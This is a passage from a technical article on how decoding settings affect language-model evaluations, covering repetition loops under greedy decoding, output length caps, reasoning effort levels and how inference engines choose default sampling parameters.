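They tested the idea on a toy task called the star graph. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths run from the root to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, and the model has to write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes forward along the correct path with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

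The only hard decision is at the root, because every other node has only one way forward. To choose correctly at the root, the model has to look ahead to find which path ends at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that Transformers fail to learn this choice from ordinary next-token training. A model that can't tell the five paths apart gives each a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14. The jump back to the start has a higher probability, 0.3, so a greedy walk goes from the start to the root and back again.

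The temperature formula shows how randomness helps such a model:

| Temperature | Confused model: jump back | Confused model: correct path | Perfect learner: correct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Raising the temperature reduces looping in the confused model but doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks, and at temperature 1 it still takes the correct path only 14% of the time. The perfect learner does best under greedy decoding.

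Pipis and colleagues saw similar behavior when they trained a small Transformer, with about 85 million parameters, on two million walks. At low temperature, it moved back and forth between the start and the root. Unlike the model in the table, it had access to its whole history, and it eventually left the root along an effectively arbitrary path.

In a variant of the task, the training walks sometimes went down a wrong path before returning. Accuracy was close to zero at temperature 0 and rose with temperature. But even at temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 105.5 steps, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. The model also assigned the jump back an average probability of about 0.35, compared with 0.3 in its training data. Shortening the paths made the correct choice easier to learn, and accuracy became nearly perfect at every temperature.

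A test on one AIME problem gives some evidence of the same mechanism in a real model. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to find the probability that the last of six alphabetically sorted letter pairs contains G. It correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response at the start of the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

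They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained at least one of the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to 8 and the teacher's fell to 32. This is a single problem, but the student's improvement is what one would expect if it gave useful steps too little probability.

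### When the same error comes back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the star graph so that each training walk took one of the five paths at random. If the walk reached the wrong endpoint, it returned to the start and again took a path at random. So the model only had to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

The model came close, but with small errors, such as 0.22 for one path and 0.19 for another. This difference hardly matters at temperature 1, but greedy decoding always chooses the path with 0.22.

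These errors persisted from one visit to the next, so the model kept returning to the same wrong path. The same path had the highest probability on 96.7% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent and had favoured no path in particular. Errors that changed randomly between visits would have done little harm, because a different path would often have had the highest probability.

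The researchers then made the training walks less likely to repeat a path. Reducing the probability of each visited path by 0.1 lowered the figure to 61.6% and made accuracy nearly perfect at every temperature. A model that had learned these walks perfectly would never repeat a path under greedy decoding, so this model was still biased towards its earlier choices.

Higher temperature works better against this kind of loop because the learned probabilities are already nearly right. In the original version of this task, walks at temperature 1 averaged 44.7 steps, 1.6 times the 27.7 steps of a perfect learner. The model that couldn't learn the correct step took more than four times as long as it should have.

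OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this several times before making a different mistake.

These explanations combine two older ideas about repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one line of research that attributes it to repetition in the training text and another that attributes it to the trained network, especially its circuits for copying earlier text. Pipis and colleagues' explanations require both, because the training text has to contain steps that go back and the network has to learn their probabilities imperfectly. Evidence from toy tasks can show that these mechanisms are sufficient to cause loops, but not how many loops they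 cause in real models.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop begins, each repetition tends to make the next more likely. Pipis and colleagues found that probabilities were fairly normal at the start of a loop and that the model's confidence grew as the loop continued. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same sharp rise in confidence in two other reasoning models. They also found that the models often repeated ideas before they repeated exact words, typically after getting stuck and writing sentences that began with "But" or "Wait".

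*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes how top-p sampling can lock a model into a loop it cannot leave. With top-p at 0.95, this happens once each next token in the repeated passage has a probability of at least 95%, because the filter then discards all the alternatives and sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding.

For example, suppose each token in a 30-token passage has a probability of 99%. Without top-p, sampling at temperature 1 has a 26% chance of departing from the passage in each repetition. With top-p at 0.95, the chance is zero.

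A low temperature makes locking easier in engines that apply it before top-p. At temperature 0.6, a token with an original probability of about 85% passes the 95% threshold. This suggests that temperature helps mostly before the loop is established.

### Loops in newer models and at normal temperatures

Later work shows that loops also occur at the temperatures developers recommend. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. They ran open models at three temperatures, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 throughout. They counted loops of repeated sentences separately from loops of repeated digits. For the two families with three sizes of reasoning model, the rates of sentence loops were:

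| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

A temperature of 0.6 does not prevent the DeepSeek distillations from looping on problems like these. On AIME 2025, the 7B model looped on only two of 30 problems at the same temperature, so the risk depends heavily on the task. The researchers changed top-k and top-p along with the temperature, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

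Duan and colleagues report no significant link between loops and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But Duan and colleagues compare models from different families with different training. Within each family in the table, the smallest model has the most sentence loops at every temperature, much as Pipis and colleagues found.

The digit loops obscure this pattern, and the test for them can flag a correct answer. It flags any repeated string of digits longer than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no problem needs that many digits. But one sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. The test would flag this answer if the model wrote one token per digit.

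Closed models looped much less often. With thinking on and the APIs' default settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each had sentence loops in 0.29% of LoopBench responses.

Newer open models still loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The smallest model, with thinking off, looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the rest. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts with thinking on and in none with thinking off.

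The researchers chose these prompts because they caused loops. On a second set of prompts, which included reworded versions of the same requests, the four Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 responses. Editing a small part of each model's weights reduced the number to 12. When the researchers allowed longer responses, some of the remaining failures in the two larger models turned into endless attempts to correct facts the models couldn't recall. This fits the idea that loops start where a model has no clear way to continue.

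Loops can also involve whole actions. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes the model calling the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. The user had tried several versions of the model and of vLLM. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

Some developers now try to prevent repetition loops through training. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centric models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, notes that greedy and low-temperature decoding make loops more frequent. The developers had each model generate loops and found the token where each loop began. They then trained the model to prefer other tokens that were already plausible under its own predictions at that point.

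Ordinary reinforcement learning can miss the problem, as *Athanor* (2026) illustrates. Athanor is a system in which AI agents research how to train language models. One agent found that its model's greedy answers often hit the length cap. Loops accounted for 238 of the 292 truncated answers on logic puzzles and 331 of 351 on programming problems, but only 46 of 486 on mathematics, where most of the rest were simply too long.

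The agent then trained the model with reinforcement learning on answers sampled at temperature 0.8. This left the greedy truncation unchanged because the sampled answers rarely looped, so training had few loops to discourage. To fix this, the agent generated a quarter of the training answers greedily and gave every looping answer a score of zero. A developer who trains and tests a model only with sampling could therefore leave greedy loops in place without noticing.

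### The argument for temperature zero

Researchers sometimes choose greedy decoding even when they know it lowers scores. In *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), sampling at temperature 0.6 reduced repetition and improved the results of the proposed method and the model it started from. The researchers still used greedy decoding in their main experiment to keep it reproducible and avoid overestimating their method.

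The usual case for temperature zero is that it removes sampling noise, makes results repeatable and represents the model as people use it.

Greedy decoding removes the noise from drawing tokens at random, which can be large. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging 16 responses per problem reduces this to 2.3 points, and averaging 64 reduces it to 1.1. *Light-R1* (2025) reports similar results, with differences of over 3 points between runs of the same model at 16 or fewer responses per problem, and about 1 point at 64.

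Averaging over many sampled responses also reduces noise, so the main advantage of greedy decoding is that it saves computing time. DeepSeek generates 64 responses per question for benchmarks that need sampling. An evaluator can keep reducing sampling error by generating as many responses as the computing budget allows, but repeating a greedy run doesn't recover the answers lost to loops. Neither method removes the uncertainty from testing only 30 problems.

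Repeatability depends on more than temperature. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested the common advice to use open-weight models at temperature zero. They had eight models classify sentences from British political manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter and 33 of its hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for about one million classifications in total.

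Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that received the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were perfectly repeatable. For five of the eight models, most of the variation came from within individual hosts rather than from switching between them.

Agreement across 100 attempts is a demanding standard. If each attempt to classify a sentence had a 1% chance of producing a different label, all 100 would agree only 37% of the time. A figure of 26% could therefore arise even if a typical repeat rarely changed the label, but an exact replication through the router would probably fail.

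The labels alone can't show why a host's answers vary. The cause may be floating-point drift, different configurations on the machines that run the model, or a requested temperature that never reaches the model. Only the last is a problem with decoding settings.

Owning the hardware doesn't guarantee repeatable reasoning either. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so rounding differences are more likely to change at least one of them than to change a label of a few tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a reasoning model's greedy responses and its accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes attention and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

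Pipis and colleagues saw this in their own experiment, where the five greedy continuations from QwQ-32B contained two distinct texts. One reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case and got it wrong.

Verma distinguishes between reproducing identical text, the same result on each task, and the same overall statistics. Someone debugging an engine may need identical text, but an evaluator running a benchmark usually needs only a stable average, which they can also get by sampling enough responses.

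The claim that temperature zero represents normal use is weakest for reasoning models. A greedy score for Qwen3 in thinking mode measures a configuration that its developer tells people not to use. Greedy decoding also distorts some models' scores more than others. In the AIME tests, loops affected 30% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy responses and only 4% of QwQ-32B's, so a greedy comparison would probably show a larger gap between them than exists at normal settings.

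Looping is arguably a real weakness that a good test should expose, which is a good reason to report a loop rate. A score that counts loops and wrong answers together doesn't distinguish between the two problems. The loop rate doesn't equal the number of points lost to looping, because loops are more common on hard problems, many of which the model would have failed anyway.

The objection is weaker for instruction-tuned models that rarely loop. Some people also use models at temperature zero, including the social scientists whom Higton and colleagues address. A greedy evaluation matches their use if they run the same model in the same way.

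Greedy decoding also remains useful for comparing two engines on the same prompts. Fixing the random seed isn't enough, because engines can use random numbers differently and draw different tokens from the same probabilities. With greedy decoding, any difference in the output must come from the software, the hardware or a setting that the evaluator missed. Pape and colleagues used this approach to trace part of Ollama's lower scores to its hidden repetition penalty.

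Loops can still distort such a comparison, because a tiny rounding difference can send one engine's response into a loop while the other's finishes normally. Evaluators should therefore count loops separately from other wrong answers, and repeat the comparison at the model's recommended temperature before assuming that users will see the same size gap.

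## Output length limits and reasoning effort

The length cap that ends a repetition loop can also cut off ordinary reasoning just before the model reaches a correct answer. The engine counts tokens and stops the response at the cap, whether or not it is finished. A reasoning effort level instead influences how much the model writes before it ends the response itself. *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

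### When the cap comes before the answer

A reasoning model writes its answer after its reasoning, so a low cap on output length cuts off the answer first. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a response can hit the cap before it contains any visible text. The API then marks the response "incomplete", and the caller still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

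Verma measured the effect of the cap by running Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding and changing nothing else:

| Cap (tokens) | Responses that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Some responses are marked correct even though they hit the cap. With a 256-token cap, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% were marked correct, so at least 18% of the cut-off responses must have been marked correct. The model may have given its answer and then kept writing.

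In a separate run with thinking turned on and a 256-token cap, the model used all its tokens on reasoning in every response and never began an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the answer parser sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. The score was 43 points below the 51.55% in the table because the reasoning left no room for an answer, but a reader might mistake the gap for evidence that thinking makes the model worse.

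Harnesses usually score a missing answer as wrong. They could also leave it out of the total, or run the question again with a higher cap. The choice matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of model A's responses would exceed the cap. With enough room, A would get 60% of those right and 90% of the rest. Model B is weaker but briefer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that would exceed the cap | 20% | 5% |
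| Accuracy on those, if they could finish | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 90% | 80% |
| Score with no cap | 84% | 79% |
| Score with the cap, missing answers wrong | 72% | 76% |
| Score with the cap, missing answers left out | 90% | 80% |

Without an output cap, model A scores 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, which is higher than model B's score. With the cap, A doesn't finish the 20% of questions on which it would have scored 60%, so its score falls to 72%, below B's. Excluding those questions puts A back above B but overstates A's score at 90%, because they were harder than average.

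A cap on output length lowers accuracy by the share of responses it cuts off multiplied by the accuracy those responses would have had. It therefore lowers the score of a model that solves hard questions through long reasoning much more than that of a model that stops reasoning early on them. Long responses tend to come from hard questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models spent more tokens on questions they got wrong. It calls this overthinking, but those questions may have been harder, which would explain both the longer reasoning and the errors.

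If an evaluator reports how many responses hit the cap, readers can work out how much the cap could have lowered the score. For example, if a model scores 72% with 20% of its responses cut off and marked wrong, its score without the cap would be between 72% and 92%. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the conditions that stop a response. Stop conditions matter because a stop sequence, a string that makes the engine end the response, can also cut off an answer.

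Verma suggests raising the cap on a sample of questions until almost no responses hit it and the score stops rising. The right value depends on the model and the task. With thinking turned off, 512 tokens are nearly enough for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. But the research group Epoch AI says gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 on GPQA Diamond, and it excluded hosts with lower limits from its tests. Some responses may hit the cap however high it is. These are probably repetition loops, and giving them more tokens only costs money.

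A low cap can still be a sensible choice. Generating tokens takes time and money, and a company that can't wait for 30,000 tokens of reasoning may want to know what a model can do with 4,000. The score then measures performance under that cap, and evaluators should report the two together.

### How a model receives an effort level

Developers have built effort controls in several ways, and the most transparent is in gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the level is set by a line of text such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. OpenAI trained the models to support three levels, with higher levels producing longer chains of thought on average. The engine runs the same loop on the same weights at every level, and the model writes more because the context has changed.

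This also means the setting has no effect if the line never reaches the model. Epoch AI found that one host didn't receive the reasoning effort level correctly and performed the same at all three levels.

Instead of a scale of reasoning effort, Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes.

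Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it can be set from 128 to 32,768 tokens, and a value of −1 lets the model adjust its thinking to the request. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the budget a soft limit, and Google's Gemini API guide says the model may overshoot or undershoot it.

Google replaced the numeric thinking budget with named levels in Gemini 3. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes these levels as relative allowances that don't guarantee a specific number of tokens. Even the lowest level, minimal, doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

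OpenAI and Anthropic also use named effort levels for their closed models. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model accepts only some of them. Recent OpenAI models also have a separate "pro" mode, which does more work for the final answer at any effort level, so the effort level alone doesn't fully describe a run on these models.

Anthropic's effort parameter affects the whole response, including tool calls. At lower levels, Claude models make fewer tool calls and combine several operations into one. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks at low effort, its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Effort can therefore affect how many files an agent reads in a coding benchmark, as well as how long it thinks about them.

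Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how the value reaches the model, but it says that the value "shapes the rendered prompt" and that changing it can invalidate stored computations for earlier parts of a conversation. This suggests that the value enters the model's context, much as it does in gpt-oss.

None of these levels fixes the number of tokens, which also depends on the question. In OpenAI's main results for gpt-oss, which use high effort, the smaller model averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem. On questions that test for social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger model averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. At low effort, at least half of the responses contained no reasoning.

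The cap and the effort level also interact. A cap of 16,000 tokens is below the smaller gpt-oss model's average response length on AIME at high effort, so it would probably cut off many responses that would have finished at medium. An evaluator who raised the effort without raising the cap could see the score fall and conclude that extra thinking hurts. For this reason, Anthropic tells users to set a large cap at its higher effort levels, and suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max.

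### Accuracy and tokens at each level

OpenAI's model card gives scores for both gpt-oss models at every level of reasoning effort. In the results below, the models had no extra tools except in the last two rows, where the tasks require them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and Tau-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents.

| Benchmark | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high |
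|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| MMLU | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% | 53.2% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| Tau-Bench Airline | 32.0% | 42.6% | 38.0% | 42.6% | 48.6% | 49.2% |

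On AIME, the smaller model at high effort beats the larger one at medium effort by almost 12 points, but on MMLU it scores slightly below the larger one at low effort. Longer reasoning helps a model solve competition mathematics problems, but it can't supply the facts that much of MMLU tests if the model never learned them.

OpenAI plots accuracy on AIME and GPQA against average response length and describes the returns on most tasks as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of length adds a similar number of points. Later points therefore require far more tokens than earlier ones.

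More reasoning effort doesn't always help. The smaller model scored 4.6 points lower on Tau-Bench Airline at high effort than at medium, but the benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance.

The benefit also depends on how hard the question is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* compares the smaller gpt-oss model at low and high effort on 160 reasoning items, sorted by how hard people found them. On the hardest third, high effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2%. On the easiest third, it brought no significant gain. The hardest third has only 52 items, so the difference is eight correct answers, but in a separate test across all the items, the advantage also grew with difficulty.

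Newer models have wider ranges of effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at its five effort levels and found that the index rose from 58 at low to 66 at max, while output grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million. That is an average of about 2.3 points per doubling of output. The last step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

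The 8-point range within this one model is larger than the differences between the leading models. At the time, the top five models on the index scored between 61 and 66, each at its highest listed effort level.

The gap can be even wider on professional tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' work products and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. The model scored 407 points higher at max effort than at low effort and used about eight times as many output tokens. On the standard Elo scale, a 407-point lead means that the model at max effort would win about 91% of direct comparisons with the same model at low effort.

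Some models gain much more from higher reasoning effort than others. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every level. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 6 points at low effort to about 25 at max.

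The highest reasoning effort level doesn't always give the best results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally said that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at max effort. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort.

### Whether two models at "high" are comparable

Because effort moves scores this much, evaluators increasingly treat it as part of the model's name. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 separately at xhigh, max, high, medium and low effort. The xhigh entry scores 50 and the max entry 49, so a higher effort setting doesn't guarantee a higher score. Vals AI, another independent tester, states in *Claude Fable 5* that its runs used max effort and temperature 1.0, and that the model allows 128,000 output tokens.

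Reporting the reasoning effort level makes a score easier to reproduce on the same model, but it doesn't make two models comparable, because each developer decides what "high" means. "High" is the top level in gpt-oss and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the third of five in Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The amount of thinking at a given effort level also differs between models. On the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million tokens at medium effort, slightly fewer than the 13.1 million Claude Fable 5.1 used at low. Sometimes models at the same level happen to use similar amounts. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives 92 million tokens for Gemini 3 Pro and 81 million for GPT-5.1, both at high effort, on an earlier version of the index.

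The meaning of an effort level can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic says it calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking. It also describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. It advises users of several models to retest the levels instead of keeping their old setting.

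Evaluators can instead compare models at their default settings. This measures what people get if they change nothing, which is useful for studying how people use a product. But a default reflects the developer's judgement about speed and price, so a model could fall in the ranking because its developer chose a default that saves customers money.

Another approach is to compare each model at its highest effort level. This suits questions about the limits of a model's abilities, including whether it has a dangerous capability that testing at medium effort could miss. It is less useful to someone choosing a model for everyday work, since few people will pay for maximum effort on every request. It also favours developers whose top level uses more compute.

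Evaluators can also match models by tokens or by cost. Tokens are an imperfect unit because models divide text differently and need different amounts of computation per token. Cost is closer to what a buyer cares about, but a price change can alter it without affecting the model's answers. For example, Anthropic cut the price of reusing stored input by 75% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis estimates saved about $1.40 per task at max effort.

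The most informative comparison gives each model's score and token use at every effort level. If one model scores higher than another while using fewer tokens, it doesn't matter what either developer calls the setting. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the older Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points more with 48% fewer. If the two models' curves of score against token use cross, which model is better depends on the user's token budget. Running every benchmark at several effort levels is expensive, though, and the highest levels cost the most.

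### Current default levels

An evaluator who leaves the effort level blank still uses one. These are some recent defaults on the developers' own APIs:

| Developer | Model | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | High |
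| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |

The OpenAI and Anthropic values come from their documentation in late November 2026. The Google values date from early September, before the release of Gemini 4. Some open-weight models have much higher defaults. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 default to max, according to the hosting provider Tinfoil.

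Defaults also change between versions. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, which turns reasoning off. OpenAI returned to medium by GPT-5.5. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and left the setting blank was comparing a model that reasoned with one that didn't. Claude's default changed less, dropping one level from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5.

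Even a single model can have more than one default. claudefa.st, an unofficial site about Claude, lists Fable 5.1's default reasoning effort as high on the API and in Anthropic's coding tool, but medium in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Google's documentation gives two defaults for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to the Gemini API guide, the model doesn't think unless the caller sets a budget. According to the Google Cloud page, it adjusts its thinking automatically and uses up to 8,192 tokens. If both pages are right, leaving the budget unset turns thinking off in the Gemini API and on in Google Cloud.

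### The change of default in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change in default effort that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, noticed. Claude Code initially defaulted to high effort for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it helped users stay within their usage limits. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

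A message in the program explained the change, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision and called the original change "the wrong tradeoff". When it published its account later that month, Claude Code defaulted to xhigh for the new Opus 4.7 and to high for every other model.

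Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Claude Code users could change the default, but people who paid for the Pro versions of Cowork or the Claude desktop app couldn't.

It is hard to say how much of the discontent came from the change in effort level, because Anthropic found two other causes. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, the model had a new instruction to write less, which reduced coding quality, with a 3% drop on one evaluation.

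The complaints from before 26 March are therefore the best evidence about the default, because neither of the other two problems existed yet. But they are only impressions, and Anthropic published no scores for the two levels. Some users may also have looked for faults because the program had notified them of the change. Fortune also notes that Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking in February, which lets the model decide how much to reason, so some users may have been reacting to that.

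Benchmarking through Anthropic's API would not have detected the change, because Claude Code sends its own effort value with each request, which overrides the API's default. The model's weights and the API stayed the same, so someone testing "Claude Opus 4.6" through the API in late March could have published an accurate score for a configuration that most Claude Code users no longer had.

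## Where default settings come from

Claude Code's effort level overrides the API's default because the API applies that default only when a request leaves the setting blank. Temperature, top-p and the other decoding settings work the same way. But with an open-weight model, several parties can set the defaults, and they often choose different values. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default temperature for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, is 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the software.

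### The developer's file

Many developers publish a file called generation_config.json alongside a model's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The file lists the developer's values for settings such as temperature, top-p and top-k in a form that inference engines can read.

The file normally gives one value per setting, which is awkward for a model with more than one mode. According to Qwen, the file for Qwen3 models contains the values for thinking mode, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With thinking off, Qwen suggests a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. If the engine reads the file, an evaluator who turns thinking off and sets nothing else still gets the thinking-mode values.

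Gaps or mistakes in a model's `generation_config.json` file affect everyone who relies on it. In *Update generation_config.json*, Hugging Face user chriswritescode proposed changing one model's file because the change was "needed to fix looping behavior in SGlang deployments".

### Which value wins inside the engine

Modular, a company that makes its own inference engine, documents an order of precedence in which the user's value comes first, then the developer's file, then the engine's own constant. taronaeo (2025) proposed the same order for llama.cpp, with the developer's values stored inside the model file itself. llama.cpp's *preset.md* describes another source of defaults, a settings file that anyone publishing a model for llama.cpp can put beside it. Companies such as Unsloth convert many models to llama.cpp's format, so these defaults may come from whoever converted the model rather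 than from its developer.

Engines usually apply the order to each setting separately, which can produce a combination that nobody chose. ywang96 (2025), a member of the vLLM project, found an example in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model whose file sets top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. On vLLM's server, a caller's temperature replaces the one in the file, but the file's top-k still leaves only one token to choose from, so the output is the same as under greedy decoding at any temperature.

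vLLM has changed its own rule. According to ywang96, one update made the developer's file the default only for the server, which receives requests over a network. Researchers can also run vLLM offline, by calling it directly from a Python script. The comments in an older example program, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, say that offline use ignored the file by default, to stay consistent with the previous version. A researcher could then have moved the same model from a script to a server, on the same version of vLLM, and got a different temperature.

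vLLM now reads the developer's settings file by default in both offline and server use. For offline use, vLLM's *Generative Models* says that the developer's values apply if the caller doesn't pass a SamplingParams object, which holds the decoding settings. Suppose a researcher runs Qwen3-8B offline and creates this object only to allow longer answers. Every setting left out takes vLLM's neutral value, so the temperature rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and top-p and top-k turn off. A server request that set only the length would keep the developer's values. The researcher can avoid the problem by loading the model's defaults first, as the example program does.

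Whoever starts the server can also configure it to ignore the developer's file, read a different one, or replace individual values. Maximum output length is an exception to the usual order of precedence. If the file sets one, vLLM applies it as a limit on every request, so a caller can set a lower maximum but not a higher one.

SGLang also reads the developer's file unless the operator chooses fixed defaults that match OpenAI's API. For settings the file omits, SGLang's *Sampling Params* lists a default temperature of 1.0, with top-p, top-k and min-p off. The default length cap in SGLang's low-level interface is 128 tokens, about a quarter of what Qwen3-8B needed for GSM8K in Verma's test.

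Ollama takes its values from a Modelfile, a configuration file packaged with each model. If the Modelfile omits them, Ollama uses a temperature of 0.8, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 40. Ollama's defaults alter the model's token probabilities and differ from llama.cpp's. *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025) listed min-p as on in llama.cpp and off in Ollama, and the repetition penalty as off in llama.cpp and on in Ollama. Ollama sets no cap on output length, but its documented default context window is only 2,048 tokens, so a long response may exceed what the model can take into account.

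### Hosts, routers and harnesses

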